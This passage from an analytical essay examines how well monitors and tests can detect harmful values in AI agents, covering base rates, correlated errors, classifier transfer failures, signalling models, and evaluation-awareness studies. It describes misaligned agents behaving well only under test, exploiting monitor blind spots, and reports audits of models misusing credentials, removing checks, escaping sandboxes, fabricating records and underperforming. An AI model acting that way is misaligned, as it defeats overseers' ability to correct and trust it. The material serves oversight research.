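| The situation changes | New kinds of harm may go unnoticed | Old signs of a goal may mislead | The agent may act differently from before |
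| The hidden state is unstable | Little effect | The goal may change with the prompt | There may be nothing lasting to certify |
| The agent recognises tests | Test results may not hold in real use | The same | The same, and more tests may not help |

### A rare value and an imperfect monitor

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it is right about most agents. Suppose 1 agent in 100 holds a dangerous value, and a monitor flags 59% of those agents and 10% of the rest. It would be right about roughly 90% of agents, but about 94% of its alarms would be false. The 59% is close to the rate at which Starace and Soule's transformer recognised Chaotic Evil agents, but the 1 in 100 and the 10% are arbitrary.

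Among 10,000 agents, 100 hold the dangerous value, and the monitor flags 59 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 others, so only 5.6% of the 1,049 flagged agents hold the value. The monitor misses 41 agents that hold it, so 0.46% of the agents it clears hold the value, compared with 1% of all agents.

A flag multiplies the odds that an agent holds the value by 0.59/0.10, or 5.9. If the monitor checks the same agent again on new evidence and its errors are independent, a second flag multiplies the odds by 5.9 again.

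| Flags in a row | Probability that the agent holds the value | Share of dangerous agents with this many flags in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 59% |
| 2 | 26% | 35% |
| 3 | 67% | 21% |
| 4 | 92% | 12% |

Requiring several flags in a row makes an alarm more believable but misses most of the dangerous agents. A better rule is to check every agent ten times and act on those with at least five flags. If the errors are independent, this rule finds 82% of the dangerous agents, and 83% of the agents it picks out are dangerous.

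But errors about the same agent are seldom independent, because whatever misled the monitor the first time is usually still there the next time. Suppose a tenth of the harmless agents write in a blunt style that this monitor can't distinguish from signs of the dangerous value. It flags these agents 59% of the time and other harmless agents 4.6% of the time, so it still flags harmless agents 10% of the time overall. A single flag is therefore as strong evidence of danger as before. But after ten checks, only about 9% of the agents with five or more flags are dangerous. Further checks can't raise this figure, because there are 9.9 blunt agents for every dangerous one and the monitor flags both at the same rate.

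Agents that run on the same language model are likely to share such quirks, so checking a thousand copies may provide little more evidence than checking one. A different kind of evidence, such as the agents' written reasoning, is more likely to correct the monitor's mistakes than another run of the same check.

False alarms are also common when a monitor looks for rare harmful acts, but a person can often resolve them by checking the record to see, for instance, whether the agent really switched off the alerts. No similar check can settle whether an agent holds a value.

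### A monitor trained on another model's behaviour

A monitor's error rates can change when the language model behind the agents changes. Starace and Soule tested this by having three other models play their game and running the classifiers on the new games without retraining them. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, are about the same size as Llama 3.1-8B, which played the original games. The third, Llama 3.3-70B, is a much larger model from the same family as Llama 3.1-8B. The researchers generated 30 games per profile with each smaller model and 15 with the larger one, and again used only games that passed the consistency test.

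| | Llama 3.1-8B (original) | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on outlook | 34.0% | 21.5% | 16.4% | 11.4% |
| Accuracy on motivation | 100% | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Wealth agents recognised | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Wanderlust agents recognised | 99% | 43% | 50% | 94% |
| Speed agents recognised | 100% | 91% | 64% | 44% |
| Safety agents recognised | 100% | 6% | 21% | 6% |
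| Average words per question | 14.2 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 40.5 |

Starace and Soule say that accuracy on outlook fell to chance for all three models. That seems too strong for Mistral and Qwen. With about 1,000 games, random guessing would nearly always score within two points of 11.1%, so the transformer was probably still detecting something about their outlooks.

The motivation results may overstate how well the classifier identifies Wealth agents. A classifier that labelled almost every agent Wealth would identify nearly all the real Wealth agents. This one missed many Safety agents, so it must have given them some other label, possibly Wealth. Starace and Soule don't report how often it wrongly labelled an agent Wealth.

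In the games played by Llama 3.3-70B, the transformer labelled 99% of agents Lawful Good and used only three of the nine outlooks. Labelling every agent Lawful Good would be right in about one game in nine, whatever the agents did, so the transformer's 11.4% accuracy doesn't measure how much their behaviour revealed.

To check whether a software fault had caused the collapse, Starace and Soule ran games played by the original Llama through the same steps. The transformer's guesses covered all nine outlooks, and the most common one made up only 14 to 19%. The motivation classifier was right every time. They concluded that the larger model's games had caused the collapse.

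They attribute it mainly to how the larger model asked questions, which are part of what the classifiers read. Its questions were nearly three times as long as the original model's, and a simple classifier could tell the two models' questions apart almost perfectly. Mistral's questions were the closest to the original model's, and Qwen's were in between. Poor role-playing doesn't seem to be the explanation, because an AI judge rated the larger model among the most faithful to its characters, though the judge scored only 12 examples per model.

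The less familiar a model's questions were, the lower the accuracy on its outlook. But this compares only three models, and their choices in the game may have differed too. Removing the questions, or rewriting them in the original model's style, would be a better test. The questions hadn't improved a recurrent network's accuracy in the earlier experiment, so a monitor might lose little accuracy by ignoring them.

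Starace and Soule say that the transformer defaulted to its prior when the games were too unfamiliar. That doesn't explain why it predicted Lawful Good, since the nine outlooks were about equally common in training and it usually predicted True Neutral for ambiguous agents.

The same kind of collapse can occur with the generous and grudging agents. After 25 encounters, the best rule for telling the 80% type from the 60% type was to guess "generous" if the agent helped at least 18 times. If an observer used this rule in a new population where generous agents help 50% of the time and grudging ones 30%, they would mistake 98% of the generous agents for grudging ones, and their overall accuracy would be 51%. Lowering the cutoff to 10 would raise their accuracy to 85%.

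The transfer test therefore doesn't show how well anyone could infer the outlooks of agents run by Mistral, Qwen or the larger Llama. To find that out, researchers would have to train new classifiers on those models' games, which Starace and Soule say they haven't done.

A failure like this could go unnoticed. A company that moved its agents to the larger model would see its monitor rate nearly all of them Lawful Good, and might take this as good news. It could protect itself by testing the monitor on agents with known profiles whenever the model changes, and by investigating any sudden change in how often each label appears.

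The results also weaken Starace and Soule's claim that observing behaviour effectively constrains agents' goals. The classifier identified goals almost perfectly only for the model it was trained on. Even correctly inferring an agent's goal doesn't constrain that goal unless someone acts on the inference.

### When bad agents imitate good ones

The agents in the 36-profile experiment had no reason to hide their outlooks. Starace and Soule expect accuracy to be substantially lower for agents that have a reason to. They point out that an agent whose behaviour looks neutral might be neutral or might be moderating its behaviour to avoid detection. It might also not have met a situation that brings out its values.

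Economists study this problem with *signalling models*, in which an agent knows its own type and chooses how to behave, and an observer who can't see the type decides how to respond. Suppose a company will deploy an agent only if it behaves well in a test. A trustworthy agent loses nothing by behaving well, an untrustworthy one loses 1 unit, and either gains 10 units from being deployed. Both types will then behave well, which economists call *pooling*, and the test leaves the observer's probabilities unchanged. If the untrustworthy agent would lose 12 units by behaving well, it would not do so, and the test would separate the two types.

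For the observer, this is like the two types that both help 70% of the time, except that here the test makes the agents behave the same way, and they might behave differently without it.

This doesn't require an agent that schemes as a person would. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) mentions Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. It also describes an evolution experiment in which researchers tried to prevent digital organisms from replicating fast by checking their replication in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the others.

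In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a company gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 tests. If it never writes insecure code in them, the company deploys it for 10,000 real tasks. The company initially sees a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it wants to write insecure code. The table extends their example to show what the company should believe if the assistant passes every test.

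| How a misaligned assistant behaves | Chance that it passes | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned | Insecure programs if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It writes insecure code in 1% of all tasks | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| It can't tell tests from real tasks and chooses the best rate for its aims | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| It always knows which tasks are tests | 100% | 50% | Up to 10,000 |

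In the second case, the assistant gains one unit for each insecure program it writes after deployment, and only for those, but the more it writes, the more likely it is to fail a test. Its best choice is to write insecure code in about one task in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing. The tests catch most misaligned assistants and limit the harm the rest do.

A developer can therefore gain a lot by making tests indistinguishable from real use. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a developer who can run copies of an agent that don't remember earlier tests. If the agent can't tell which tasks are real, the developer can screen out misaligned agents as reliably as it likes by adding more tests. This still holds if the agent gets some information about whether a task is real.

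Tests are less useful when an agent can get conclusive evidence that it is in real use. Kovařík and colleagues consider an agent that is likely to see something in real use that could never occur in a test. It may do best to behave well until then, in which case no number of tests will catch it. If the agent can recognise tests more easily than real use, it may instead misbehave in ordinary-looking tasks, because these are more likely to be real. Some tests may look ordinary too, so running more tests makes it more likely that one will catch the agent. Whether more testing helps therefore depends on what the agent can recognise, which the developer may not know.

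Chen and colleagues also show that a developer may not need to exclude every misaligned agent. Suppose the developer gains 1 unit from a good act and loses 1 from a bad one, while the agent gains 3 from a bad act and loses 1 from a good one. The developer gains overall if the agent behaves well more than half the time, and the agent gains overall if it behaves well less than three quarters of the time. Both gain between those limits, and tests can push the agent towards the upper one. Deploying such an agent would be acceptable if it made occasional minor mistakes, but not if its bad acts could cause a disaster.

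Agents may also hide what they can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models agents that can pretend to be less capable than they are but can't fake abilities they lack. In these models, if the more capable agents are better aligned, a developer can give more freedom to agents that prove their ability, and do as well as if it knew every agent's type. If they are worse aligned, the developer would like to restrict them, but they can underperform to avoid the restrictions. Testing is then futile, and the developer can do no better than give all agents the same permissions.

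### Whether current models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats the ability to tell tests from real use separately from the tendency to think about the difference and act on it. It describes an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models judged how likely 1,000 transcripts were to come from tests. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model would give the test transcript the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For transcripts of agents at work, the figure reached 95%.

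Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of all six models it studied, though the models may not use that information.

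Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they think they are in a test. Counting such statements gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise a test, because they can recognise one without mentioning it.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make models look safer. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in comparable real use of the company's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones.

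A model's success depended heavily on what it thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warnings for such instructions. Someone who saw only the failures might conclude that these models didn't care about warnings, though many of the failures may have come from a false belief about the test. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

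*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a different measure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading internal activations examined transcripts of the company's automated behavioural audits. In 43% of them, a judge found that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were 32 to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, the 43% is a reason to trust the audit less, but it doesn't show whether the audit's results are too favourable or too harsh.

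A small outside experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), did measure such a change. peralice gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It covers one task with one added sentence, and telling a model that it is being tested is different from letting it work this out.

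These studies show that developers can't assume a model will behave the same way in real use as it does in a test. None of them measures how often a model holds a harmful value and hides it during tests.

### Whether monitoring has to verify values

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) warned that good results on every test, including tests for deception, might reveal less about a system's ultimate objectives than people would like. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this concern as a conditional theorem. If agents can respond to signs that they are being tested, two agents can behave identically in every test but differently elsewhere, so passing the tests shows only that an agent behaves well in them.

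Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to show that such an agent can exist. It complied perfectly when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation, but not when the prompt only implied one. The theorem doesn't depend on why an agent responds to signs of a test, so a model that has learned to associate good behaviour with the usual format of tests causes the same problem as one that deceives deliberately.

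The argument is sound, but it shows only that behaviour can't verify values with certainty. It doesn't show how common agents that behave well only in tests are. A developer who knows how a model was trained may have good reason to doubt that it is one of them, much as people reasonably reject the idea that the woman at the pharmacy wishes her neighbour ill, but that reason can't come from the test results. There is also a more ordinary uncertainty, because Bellot and colleagues showed that even an agent that ignores signs of a test may act differently when its environment changes.

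The opposing position is that a monitor doesn't need to verify values as long as it catches harmful acts in time. Bergemann and colleagues argue similarly that people can shape an AI system's behaviour without understanding how it works inside, just as an auctioneer can raise money without knowing how bidders' brains make choices.

A monitor that is poor at identifying values could still limit repeated harm. If it catches each harmful act with probability 0.59, and the company stops the agent at the first one it catches, an agent that keeps trying commits an average of 0.7 harmful acts before it is caught. The chance that it commits five in a row without being caught is about 1%. That could be enough protection against small, reversible harms, but not against a single act that could cause a disaster, which would succeed 41% of the time.

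This calculation again assumes that the monitor's errors are independent. If the monitor misses one kind of act every time, the agent can repeat it indefinitely. Kovařík and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent can choose a harmful act that the evaluator can't distinguish from good behaviour. A misaligned agent then never has to behave well in a test, however many the evaluator runs.

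People can miss harmful acts even when an automated check finds them. At first, peralice thought that runs marked as cheating were false alarms, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions seemed honest. A closer look showed that the descriptions didn't match the code.

A monitor that reads the record a day later can help restore a deleted file, but it can't retrieve private data that an agent has already sent out. A company would need to hold irreversible actions like this until the monitor has checked them, or not allow the agent to take them.

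Replacing verification with incentives may still leave the problem of determining whether an agent is aligned. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' models, a weak monitor controls a stronger agent by choosing how to reward it, and the designer can arrange the options so that the agent always does what people want. This works even if the designer doesn't know the monitor's own bias. But the model assumes that the monitor can observe the stronger agent's alignment, perhaps by reading its reasoning, which is hard in practice.

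The second position seems right for many everyday risks, but it relies on the monitor's ability to detect and stop particular acts, rather than on a claim about the agent's values. Researchers can test that ability by having agents attempt such acts under controlled conditions and counting how many the monitor catches. A clean record in real use can then support a limited conclusion. If the monitor catches every harmful act and finds none in 3,000 tasks, and future tasks resemble those, researchers can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful acts is below 0.1%. If the monitor catches only 59% of such acts, the limit rises to 0.17%, which would allow up to about 1,700 harmful acts in a million tasks. The record provides no assurance about new kinds of tasks.

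### What developers say their monitoring shows

In its recent account of its methods, as Infobae reports it, OpenAI makes claims mainly about behaviour. The company uses fixed tests to compare models and detect when a new one is worse. It also observes models during training and real use, including internal use, and gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness can lead the company to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use. Even simulations based on real conversations can fail, because a model may notice inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses.

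The auditing agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking their progress, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, or invented records without telling the user. These findings are good evidence that the models sometimes do such things, since one case is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. They don't show how often the audits miss other failures.

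Anthropic also warns in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken those tests as evidence about alignment, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company says the models may also understand their monitoring better than researchers think, which would reduce confidence that they can't exploit gaps in it. Anthropic has made its tests more realistic by basing some of them on real internal transcripts, but it plans to keep parallel lines of argument rather than rely on this alone.

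Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often seem misaligned in practice, although Anthropic's descriptions of them, for example in their system cards, would lead readers to expect very well-aligned models. One complaint is that AI systems barely seem to try on tasks where the quality of the work is very hard to check. This is one person's impression of models that Anthropic has since replaced, and weak effort can come from a lack of ability as well as from bad aims. But a monitor that looks for harmful acts would probably miss this problem, because an agent that presents poor work as its best may never set off an alarm.
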